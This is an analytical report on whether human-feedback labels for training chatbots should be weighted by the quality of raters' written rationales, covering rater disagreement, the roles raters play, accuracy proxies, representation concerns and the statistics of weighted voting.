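# Weighting human feedback by the quality of raters' stated reasons

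## Human feedback, disagreement among raters, and the proposal to weigh reasons

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. Raters produce two main kinds of label. A preference label records which of two answers the rater thinks is better. A safety label records whether the rater thinks an answer is harmful or breaks a rule. Developers then use the labels to adjust the chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI systems now do part of this judging, but people still do some of it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

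Raters often disagree, and developers usually resolve this with a vote or an average that counts every rater equally. Some labelling projects also ask raters for a rationale, a sentence or two explaining their judgment, so developers could instead give more weight to raters who give better reasons. The idea is appealing, since juries also hear arguments before they vote. Whether it would make labels more accurate is an empirical question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from outside AI, including from forecasting tournaments and psychology.

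### From labels to a reward model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version of RLHF into four steps. Raters rank a chatbot's outputs by some criterion. Where several raters judged the same output, developers pool their rankings. They then train a reward model on the pooled rankings to score any output. Finally, they fine-tune the chatbot to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels, but they need the labels just as much.

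Pooling raters' scores involves several choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA pooled them. Three to five raters saw each prompt with two responses. Each rater picked a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and wrote a justification. The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the item. For example, they would drop an item with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also dropped the 22% of items whose average rounded to zero.

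This raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.878 for the final ones. But much of the rise comes from removing the people who disagreed, so it can't show that the remaining labels are right. If four raters score an item 2, 2, 2 and −3, the final score is 2, regardless of what the fourth rater wrote in the justification box.

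In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which human testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall label "unsafe". The number of raters per conversation was far more than the typical three to five.

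The reward model learns from pairs. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score it gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_c$ be the response that raters chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. In the common Bradley–Terry approach, the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small:

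$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. The formula does not account for whether the raters chose well, so a wrong label changes the model as much as a right one. The errors carry over to outputs that no rater saw, because the reward model scores those too.

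A weight, a number that sets how much one label counts, can enter this formula as a multiplier. Wang and colleagues similarly multiplied the loss by the strength of the raters' preference (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better"). The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test made of response pairs with a known better answer, against 91.5 without the multiplier. A method for counting some labels more than others therefore already exists, but deciding which labels should count more is harder.

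### Why raters disagree

Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Raters who make an effort can also get it wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue and expertise among the factors that affect human judgments, and warns that raters may prefer a fluent but wrong answer.

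Instructions cause trouble too. Coyne points to OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Harmless by whose standard? A rater could apply company policy, their own view or their community's, and Coyne suspects that this helps explain why agreement is so often low. That is a plausible guess, though he offers no measurement of it. (He also distinguishes three roles that raters can play, which matters for what an accurate label even is.)

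Raters also differ in ways that care and clear instructions would not remove. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed everyday chatbot prompts to 15,000 people in five countries and asked them to choose among four replies, most of them written to reflect different values. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they favoured traditional or secular replies, and in whether they favoured replies that stressed security or self-expression.

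In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) hand-sorted disagreements in two preference datasets by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Prompts that allowed more than one reading contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in the responses, which one rater may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the sorting, but it seems believable that disagreements in which one rater is simply more accurate may well be a minority on preference labels. The researchers also found that reward models trained on majority votes favoured one response about as strongly where raters had split as where they had agreed.

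Safety labels look more promising for finding accurate raters, though the evidence is ambiguous. In the DICES data, trust and safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation. With around a hundred raters per conversation, random errors should mostly cancel out, so a gap this large and one-sided points to something systematic. The crowd may have kept missing harms that the experts noticed, or the experts, who write the company's rating guidelines, may have applied a stricter standard. Finding the more accurate members of the crowd would fix the problem only in the first case.

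### Three raters and one answer

In an invented example, a person tells a chatbot that they have a heavy cold and have been taking a cold and flu remedy from the pharmacy every six hours. They ask whether they can also take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) for a headache. The chatbot says yes, gives the usual adult dose and the daily maximum, recommends plenty of fluids, and advises seeing a doctor if the headache lasts more than three days. Three raters label the answer using the rule that an answer is unsafe if following it could harm the person.

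- Rater A, safe: "Standard painkiller, standard dose, advice to see a doctor at the end. Nothing wrong here."
- Rater B, safe: "Clear, polite and easy to follow. Gives the correct dose and the daily maximum. Paracetamol is one of the most widely used painkillers and is gentle on the stomach. Also recommends fluids, which help with a cold, and a doctor if the headache lasts."
- Rater C, unsafe: "The dose is right for someone taking only paracetamol. But this person is already on a cold and flu remedy, and many of those contain paracetamol too. With no warning to check the packet, they could easily take double the dose."

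Many cold and flu remedies do contain paracetamol, and too much of it can damage the liver, so Rater C is right under the rule. A majority vote still makes the pooled label "safe". A weighted vote would reverse this only if C's label counted for more than A's and B's combined.

Which rationale is best depends on what one scores. Someone who counted reasons would rank B's first, since it is the longest and gives the most reasons, all of them reasonable and all on the same side. Someone who looked for a weighing of two sides would pick C's, which concedes something to the other view before giving the fact that decides the case. The example also favors the proposal, because the rater who weighs both sides happens to be right. One could easily write another in which a thoughtful, balanced rationale ends in the wrong label.

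### The argument in six premises

The proposal is to score each rationale, turn the score into a weight, and pool the labels with those weights. This is worth doing only if six things are true.

1. The label has a correct answer. The safety rule supplies one in the paracetamol case. If two raters merely differ over how long an answer should be, neither is more accurate and there is nothing for the weights to track.
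2. Rationales carry information about who is right. Raters who are right must, on average, write something recognisably different from raters who are wrong.
3. People or software can score that information reliably. There may be little text to go on: Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked more than 6,400 raters for justifications of just 10 to 50 words. All three rationales above would fit.
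4. The score adds to cheaper signals. Developers can already time raters, look for uniform answers, and check raters against gold labels, meaning labels that they take as correct. If those checks already single out the careless raters, scoring prose may be a waste of money.
5. Weighting by the score improves the pooled labels. This doesn't follow from the fourth premise. A real but weak signal might change hardly any labels, and badly chosen weights could throw away the benefit of averaging over several people.
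6. The benefit survives once raters know about the scoring. If pay depends on the score, Rater B can learn to add "some might worry about other medicines, but" without checking a single packet. Raters could also have a chatbot write the rationale. The HelpSteer3 project forbade its raters to use such tools, but a ban is hard to enforce on people working remotely.

Some premises would have worse consequences than others if they were false. If the fourth is false, developers pay for scores they didn't need. If the sixth is false, the weights could favour people who are good at sounding careful, which might be worse than counting everyone equally.

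### Three uses of a rationale

A rater's rationale can indicate how reliable the rater is, provide evidence about the item being rated, or serve as extra training text for a model. This report mainly covers the first use, but studies of the other two are easy to mistake for evidence about it.

A developer can treat C's rationale as a sign of how reliable C is. Someone who reads a question that closely may label other answers well too, including on subjects where the developer doesn't know the truth. Some existing practice comes close to this. Zhang and colleagues had people audit written explanations as one of several quality checks for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons, 44% of them with an explanation. An audit like that is meant to catch bad work, while the proposal would also involve grading the acceptable work.

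The developer can also treat the same rationale as evidence about the item and check the packet. If the remedy contains paracetamol, the label should be "unsafe", regardless of who C is or how well C writes. This may often be the better use of a good rationale, though someone with the time and knowledge has to check each one. It also overlaps with the first use, because a scorer who gives C a high mark based on their own knowledge of cold remedies has in effect labelled the answer again. So when a study finds that highly scored reasons go with correct labels, the reason may be that the scorers could already tell which label was correct.

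The evidence from AI training is most direct for the third use, but it is mixed. The simplest method is to train a model to write rationales like those of the raters. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, reward models that learned to write the full justification before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while models that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. More elaborate methods do better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique before they choose, and found that 20 to 30% of the models' correct choices typically came with a flawed critique. With only two options, a model can often be right by luck. Rewarding the models for critiques that matched human ones improved their choices.

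Li, Wang and colleagues (*EnGRICH*, 2026) used 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a sound critique should cover, then applied it to 48,000 more pairs that had labels but no critiques. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their smaller reward model scored 69.2 and their larger one 70.3, compared with 65.9 and 67.4 when the reward depended on the labels alone. When the models were trained only to imitate the critiques, the smaller one did slightly worse than its untrained version and the larger one somewhat better.

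These results are good evidence that human rationales contain useful information about the answers they discuss. They give the second premise only some indirect support, because the successful methods treat the human critique as the standard for the model to match. They don't compare one rater's reasons with another's, which a developer would need to do with A, B and C.

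## What it means for a label to be accurate

The first premise requires that a label have a correct answer. Whether it does depends partly on the question and partly on what the developer wants from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and "accurate" means something different in each: raters can extend the designers' own judgment, give evidence, or exercise authority on the public's behalf.

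### Coyne's three roles

When raters stand in for designers who lack the time to look at every output, a label is accurate if the designers would have given it too. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers took roughly this view. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Weighting by reasons can work here, but the scorer should judge only whether the rater has understood the designers' instructions. A rater who argues well that the instructions are misguided, and labels accordingly, has given a wrong label. Since the designers define the right answer, they can also check raters directly by labelling some items themselves, so the rationales may add little.

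Raters who give evidence tell the designers something they don't already know. Coyne divides this role by what the evidence is about. When it is about a fact, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, an accurate label is a true one. Weighting by reasons makes the most sense in this case, because people who know why a dose is dangerous can often explain the reason.

The evidence can also concern what a community believes, such as whether an expression is offensive. If the developer asks raters to estimate how most people would react, some estimates will be closer than others, and it could be reasonable to trust the raters who explain theirs well. If the developer instead polls a representative sample about their own reactions, a sincere answer can't be wrong, but the pooled result can be if its mix of answers differs from the community's. Giving extra weight to good writers could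 cause that difference. Coyne adds that developers should keep the percentages rather than reduce them to a yes or no, because they are trying to estimate the spread of opinion.

When raters hold authority, their labels count because of who they are. A randomly chosen, representative group acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and can settle a question that has no correct answer. In this role, an individual label is inaccurate only if the rater misreads the question or clicks at random. Legislatures don't give extra votes to the members who speak best, though reasons are still useful because one member might persuade another before the vote.

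Some combinations of roles are incoherent. A developer who recruits a representative sample of the public and then drops the members who disagree with the designers undermines the point of recruiting them. Evidence and authority fit together better. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Weighting the jurors' votes might help a jury find the truth, but it would weaken the authority that comes from random selection.

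### Five hard examples

The roles are easier to tell apart in particular cases. The table lists what would settle the label under each one.

| Item | Extending the designers' judgment | Giving evidence | Holding authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot says 17 × 24 = 398 | The designers want correct sums, so the true answer (408) | The true answer | A vote can't change the product |
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug | The designers defer to medicine | What the dose does to a patient | The public can decide how much risk is acceptable, but not what the dose does |
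| An answer promotes a brand, against a written policy | The designers' reading of their policy | Whether the text fits the policy's wording | The public could change the policy |
| A chatbot tells an offensive joke | Whether the designers want their product to tell it | How many people in the community take offence | Whether the public wants chatbots to tell it |
| A rater picks the better of two poems | The house style | Which poem more readers like | Little that needs a public vote |

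The sum has a correct answer whichever role the raters play. Feedback on it also needs weighting the least, because the developer can compute the answer with a calculator.

The dose also has a correct answer, but most raters lack the knowledge to find it, and a checker can miss a mistake even with written standards from experts. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three AI models looked for errors in medical answers using the criteria of HealthBench, a large test of medical AI. On dosage errors, they scored between 0.555 and 0.630, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A rater who writes down the correct dose and its source could therefore be very useful.

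When raters label against a written policy, the designers' reading of it decides what counts as a breach, but raters can apply that reading only if they know it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among people who said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.15 among those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. The short definition therefore did not improve agreement. A developer with noisy policy labels should probably rewrite the instructions before scoring raters' reasons.

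The label for the joke depends on the wording of the question. An answer to "Would most people find this offensive?" is evidence about a community, while an answer to "Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke?" is closer to a vote. Expertise is also harder to interpret here than with drug doses. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that communities have reclaimed, cites research in which amateur raters labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both groups had training. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the experts' labels aren't necessarily better than the amateurs'.

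Nobody can be wrong about which of two poems they prefer. Coyne would probably leave the choice to the designers, as he largely does with a chatbot's tone, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. A rationale can still contain facts, for example that the user asked for a sonnet and one poem has 13 lines. But those facts help determine whether the chatbot followed the request, which is a separate question from which poem is better.

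### Stand-ins for the truth

To test whether good reasons go with accurate labels, researchers need to know which labels are accurate. They usually have to use a proxy for accuracy.

Gold labels are the most common standard for accuracy. Aroyo and colleagues report that, for the DICES data, one trust and safety expert labelled each conversation and wrote down a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. These experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels are good evidence of the designers' judgment but less certain evidence of whether a conversation is harmful.

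Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied where individual DICES raters depart from the gold labels. They fitted a small set of rules to each rater's labels and another to the experts' labels, then compared the two. Some raters had misread the task and marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had said something vile. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful statement, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the researchers think the guidelines left the matter open. A developer who checked raters against the gold labels would penalize all these raters equally, although only those who misread the task had clearly made a mistake. However, these raters were all stricter than the experts, while most of the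 gap between the DICES crowd and the experts comes from the crowd being more lenient, so that gap remains largely unexplained.

A panel of experts may not establish which label is accurate either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight 5-point scales, after 90 minutes of joint training. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least on answers about ADHD, though the difference was only about 0.14 points.

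The psychiatrists agreed least about whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both reasons are sensible, so weighting one above the other means choosing between two clinical philosophies. Jafari and colleagues consider the conflict irreducible. That may be too pessimistic for this scale, because a one-line rule about disclaimers would probably have brought the ratings much closer together, though someone would still have had to choose the rule.

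Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and neither leniency nor the criterion explained 81.8% of it. Some physicians may still be better raters than others, since equally lenient physicians can differ in skill. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a case more than doubled the odds of a split, though it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty had no effect. Where context is missing, supplying it seems more promising than giving some physicians more weight.

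Later outcomes work well for checking forecasts, because events eventually settle the questions, but they can rarely be used to check safety labels. Jafari and colleagues point out that the effects of a mental health answer unfold over months and years, after the rating has been made. Outcomes can also mislead when a bad answer happens to do no harm. In the paracetamol example, the person's cold remedy might turn out to contain no paracetamol, but Rater C would still have been right to call the answer unsafe, because the chatbot didn't know that either.

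Agreement between raters is the easiest stand-in for accuracy to measure, and some methods estimate raters' reliability from it alone. But raters can agree on a mistake, as Raters A and B do about the paracetamol. Detailed guidelines can also produce agreement without making the labels right. Röttger and colleagues' guidelines brought average agreement to 94%, and guidelines with a bad definition of hate speech could presumably have done the same. Coyne advises against judging raters by agreement or gold labels when they represent a population, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

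### Disagreement that lasts

Human raters disagree a great deal about safety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for agreement in the DICES data, on a scale like kappa's, and finds that raters' demographics predict their labels only weakly. AI raters also disagree. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label another safety dataset, each pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items.

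In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately picked many borderline prompts, so the data can't show how often people disagree in general. Men, liberals and more educated raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ones. But such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits, whereas features of the prompts explained 27%.

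The rest of the disagreement may be sincere, since two people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree about what a chatbot should say. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet reliably separate sincere differences of belief from carelessness and badly designed tasks. This is a serious gap for the weighting proposal, because weights can only correct errors.

### The objection from representation

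When raters are meant to represent a population, weighting their labels by the quality of their stated reasons reduces the influence of people who write less well. They may have had less schooling or be writing in a second language, neither of which makes their view of whether a joke is offensive less valid.

Suppose 100 raters represent a country where 60% of people have no degree. They vote on whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a certain joke. Of the 60 without a degree, 42 say yes, and of the 40 graduates, 10 say yes, so refusal wins with 52%. Now suppose graduates write better rationales on average, so their votes count 1.5 times as much. The yes votes now have a weight of 57 out of 120, so refusal loses with 47.5%. The weighting has reversed the decision without correcting anyone's mistake, as a literacy test for voters might.

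These numbers are invented, and the small effects in PluriHarms suggest that real shifts would usually be smaller. A developer could fix each group's total weight in advance so that graduates as a whole couldn't gain influence. But fluent writers would still gain influence within every group, and a company that promises people an equal say breaks its promise even if the result stays the same. Any weighting by prose quality would be hard to defend in this role.

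Companies have begun to collect written reasons from the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to value-laden prompts and explained their choices. They could write in their native language but had to be able to read English, and OpenAI lists this requirement as a source of selection bias.

The participants also wrote criteria for a good answer, and the quality of that text did affect whose input was kept. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". They then made a shorter version of at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. This filtering is milder than weighting people, since participants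 also rated criteria that the researchers had supplied. In a follow-up test, scores from the short version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76% of comparisons, against 75% for the full version. However, agreement with a combined ranking is a poor test of whether the short version lost minority views.

The best reply to the objection is to collect factual and value questions separately, following Coyne's advice to split annotation into distinct dimensions. In the paracetamol case, a developer could ask raters whether cold remedies often contain the drug and how much this person might end up taking, and weight those answers by the quality of the raters' reasons. It could then ask how much checking a chatbot may leave to the user, and count every answer equally.

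Some evidence suggests that the separation matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same things differently when they answer a factual question than when they judge whether those facts break a rule. The gap ranged from 8% for images of clothing under a dress code to 20% for images of dogs, SciTechDaily reported, and people were more lenient when they judged violations directly. So a developer can't just collect the facts and work out the value judgment from them.

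Separating factual questions from normative ones can be difficult, though. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and the share classified as normative ranged from 71% to 91% across the models. Oesterling and colleagues also note that clarifying a vague rule often requires a value judgment. The split works well for the cold remedy, where someone can look up the ingredients, but the offensive joke may have hardly any factual part to weight.

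## How weights change pooled labels

When a label has a correct answer, the best weight for each rater depends on that rater's accuracy. A developer rarely knows how accurate the raters are, so the proposal in effect estimates this from their rationales. It depends on rough estimates being good enough to improve the pooled labels (premise 5), and on rationales adding information that cheaper ways of estimating accuracy don't provide (premise 4).

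### The best weight for a rater

Suppose that raters label an answer "safe" or "unsafe", that either label is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If the answer is in fact unsafe, the chance of seeing a given set of votes is $p_i$ for everyone who voted "unsafe", multiplied by $1-p_i$ for everyone who voted "safe". If the answer is in fact safe, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ swap places. Dividing one chance by the other gives the odds that the answer is unsafe:

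$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i\ \text{voted unsafe}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \ \prod_{i\ \text{voted safe}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote counts for its own label with a weight of

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the label with the larger total wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their "safe" is evidence for "unsafe". If all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal too, and a majority vote is already the best rule, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also proves.

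If three raters have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, a majority vote is right when at least two of them are right. All three are right with probability 0.288, only the two weaker raters with probability 0.072, and the strongest rater plus exactly one other with probability 0.384, so the majority vote is right 74.4% of the time. The log-odds weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. Since 1.39 is more than 0.41 + 0.41, the strongest rater always decides, and the weighted vote is right 80% of the time. Ignoring the two weaker raters is best here, although four raters like them could together outvote the strong one.

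### What a weak signal buys

Few rationales will separate raters as cleanly as 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose instead that raters are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so that most of them fall between 62% and 78%. Suppose also that some feature of their rationales, such as whether they weigh two sides, has a correlation of 0.2 with their accuracy. These figures are invented. A rater who scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean on the feature then has an expected accuracy of

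$$0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.08 \times z = 0.70 + 0.016z$$

A value one standard deviation above the mean is 0.716 and gets a weight of about 0.92, while a value one standard deviation below is 0.684 and gets about 0.77.

With three raters, these weights are mathematically correct but produce the same labels as a plain majority vote. They could matter only when one rater disagrees with the other two, and even two low-scoring raters have a combined weight of 1.54, compared with 0.92 for one high-scoring rater. To outvote two average raters, a rater would need an expected accuracy above 84.5%, which means scoring nine standard deviations above the mean on the feature.

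Weights help when there are only two raters, because a disagreement leaves no majority. A high scorer and a low scorer disagree on about 42% of items, and the high scorer is right on about 54% of those. Always siding with the high scorer gives 71.6% accuracy, compared with 70% for tossing a coin when they disagree.

Even a much better signal would improve the result only modestly, because the raters in this example don't differ much. Suppose the developer knew each rater's exact accuracy, and a pool had one rater at 78% and two at 62%. The majority vote would be right 75.2% of the time and the weighted vote 78%. Weighting helps more when some raters are excellent and others are close to guessing.

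### Larger pools, shared mistakes and single labels

Adding raters lets the weights overturn a majority in a few more cases. If every rater scores one standard deviation above or below the mean, the smallest pool in which this can happen has 13 raters, with all six high scorers voting one way and all seven low scorers the other. That split would occur on fewer than one item in 10,000. A majority of 13 independent raters is already right about 94% of the time, so there are also fewer errors to correct.

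Berend and Kontorovich's results give a rough idea of how much the weights help in a very large pool. With the best weights, the chance of error falls roughly exponentially with a sum to which each rater contributes $(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\,w_i$. An average rater, with an accuracy of 0.70, contributes 0.169. A high scorer and a low scorer contribute 0.171 on average, so knowing who scored high helps about as much as adding one rater for every hundred.

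All of this assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption. Raters A and B in the paracetamol example both miss the hidden ingredient, and most people might. If only 30% of raters would notice it, a majority vote of three raters is right 22% of the time and a majority vote of 13 is right only 6% of the time, so hiring more raters makes the pooled label worse.

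Shared mistakes also change the best weights. If A and B always make the same mistakes, their two votes carry only as much information as one. In the example above, C's weight of 0.92 should then beat the pair's 0.77. A weak signal could decide such a case, but only if the developer knew that A and B err together, which is hard to learn from a few shared items.

Rationales are perhaps most promising as signals about individual labels instead of about raters. People who are right 70% of the time overall may be nearly certain to be right when they have checked the packet and not much better than chance when they have skimmed it. The correctness of single labels varies far more (a standard deviation of 0.46) than accuracy does between raters (0.08). The same correlation of 0.2, now between the feature and the correctness of one label, gives high-scoring labels an accuracy of 79% and low-scoring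 ones 61%. Their weights are 1.33 and 0.44, so one high-scoring label outvotes two low-scoring ones. In a pool of those three labels, weighting raises accuracy from 74.7% to 79.2%. When two raters disagree, the higher-scoring label is right 71% of the time, compared with 54% when the feature predicts only the rater's overall accuracy.

However, a correlation of 0.2 with whether one label is right is much harder to achieve than the same correlation with a person's long-run accuracy, because luck affects each label but averages out over many. A study that finds a modest correlation between a feature of people's writing and their long-run accuracy therefore doesn't show that the feature can pick out their correct labels.

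### Filtering raters or asking for another label

Filtering gives some labels a weight of zero. This is usually wasteful if the raters are better than chance, because even a weak rater's vote contains some information. If one rater is right 71.6% of the time and two others are right 68.4% of the time, a plain majority vote is right 77.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the best rater alone. A developer who discards raters based on a weak signal could therefore easily get less accurate labels than by ignoring the signal.

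Filtering makes more sense for spammers, who contribute nothing, but finding them is difficult. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that judge raters by their labels alone, using the DICES data and a survey of crowd workers, both of which still included known spammers. The methods often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the rest, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, every method moved the average label further from the genuine raters' average.

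Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's, and the few spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Genuine raters' answers varied more. A filter that looks for erratic people can therefore remove someone like C and keep a person who clicks "safe" on everything. Rationales might help, since that person would have to write a plausible reason each time, though a chatbot could do that for them.

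Asking for another label is often the strongest alternative to weighting. When two raters disagree, a third rater with average accuracy picks the right label 70% of the time, compared with 54% for siding with the higher-scored rationale. This raises overall accuracy to 78.4%. The extra label costs money, but so does asking both raters to write reasons on every item, including the 58% on which they agree. The advantage again depends on raters making mistakes independently. For the cold remedy, a third crowd worker may well miss the ingredient too, so the developer would do better to ask a pharmacist.

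### Cheaper signals of accuracy

Gold questions measure accuracy most directly: the developer mixes in some items with known answers and counts how many each rater gets right. A few questions give a noisy estimate. Someone who gets five out of five would get an infinite weight if the developer took the result at face value. Berend and Kontorovich derive a more cautious weight for a rater with $k$ correct answers out of $m$:

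$$\hat{w}_i = \log\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the developer's prior beliefs about raters. With both set to 1, a rater who answers five out of five questions correctly gets a weight of 1.79, and one who answers eight out of ten correctly gets 1.10 instead of the face-value 1.39. In one of their simulations with five experts, face-value log-odds weights needed about 60 test questions per expert on average to overtake a cruder rule that weights people by how far they score above 50%.

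Even so, a few gold questions predict a rater's accuracy better than a weak text feature does. For the invented raters above, the score on one gold question has a correlation of 0.17 with true accuracy, and the score on two has 0.24. A text feature with a correlation of 0.2 therefore falls between the two. Ten questions raise the correlation to 0.49, and 50 raise it to 0.78. A developer with a modest stock of reliable gold labels should probably spend money on gold questions before scoring raters' prose.

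Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, show that weighting workers by reliability may add little once a developer has used gold questions. In one of their datasets, 4,091 crowd workers had made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, and the organisers had already removed workers who failed easy gold comparisons. Counting the remaining workers equally put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.21% for the best method that also estimated each worker's reliability. Reliability weights helped more on a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, which had no reported screening. There, the best method reached 70.0%, compared with 68.0% for equal counting. The gap became large when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44% of the pool. Weights therefore seem most useful where nobody has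 done basic quality control.

Some fields have few items with known answers to use as gold questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) note in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the evidence for weighting experts by test scores comes from estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events. They add that probabilities take many more test questions to score reliably. They therefore tried substitutes for test scores, including measures of the experts' reasoning.

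Forecasters build up a track record as events settle their questions. The Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of the "superforecasters", the top 2%, kept their status the following year. If 0.65 replaced 0.2 in the example above, the weights would be 1.11 and 0.61, and the higher-scored of two disagreeing raters would be right 62% of the time. Two low scorers would still narrowly outvote one high scorer. Past scores may track skill more closely than 0.65 suggests, since luck affects the scores in both years. But raters build up a comparable record only where someone later establishes the right label.

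Raters' reliability can be estimated from how much they agree with each other, without known answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two alternating steps. Starting from a rough guess such as the majority vote, the software computes how probable each label is for each item. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label when the true label is "safe" and when it is "unsafe", and uses these error rates to recompute the probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because the error rates for safe and unsafe items are separate, the method can distinguish a strict rater from a careless one.

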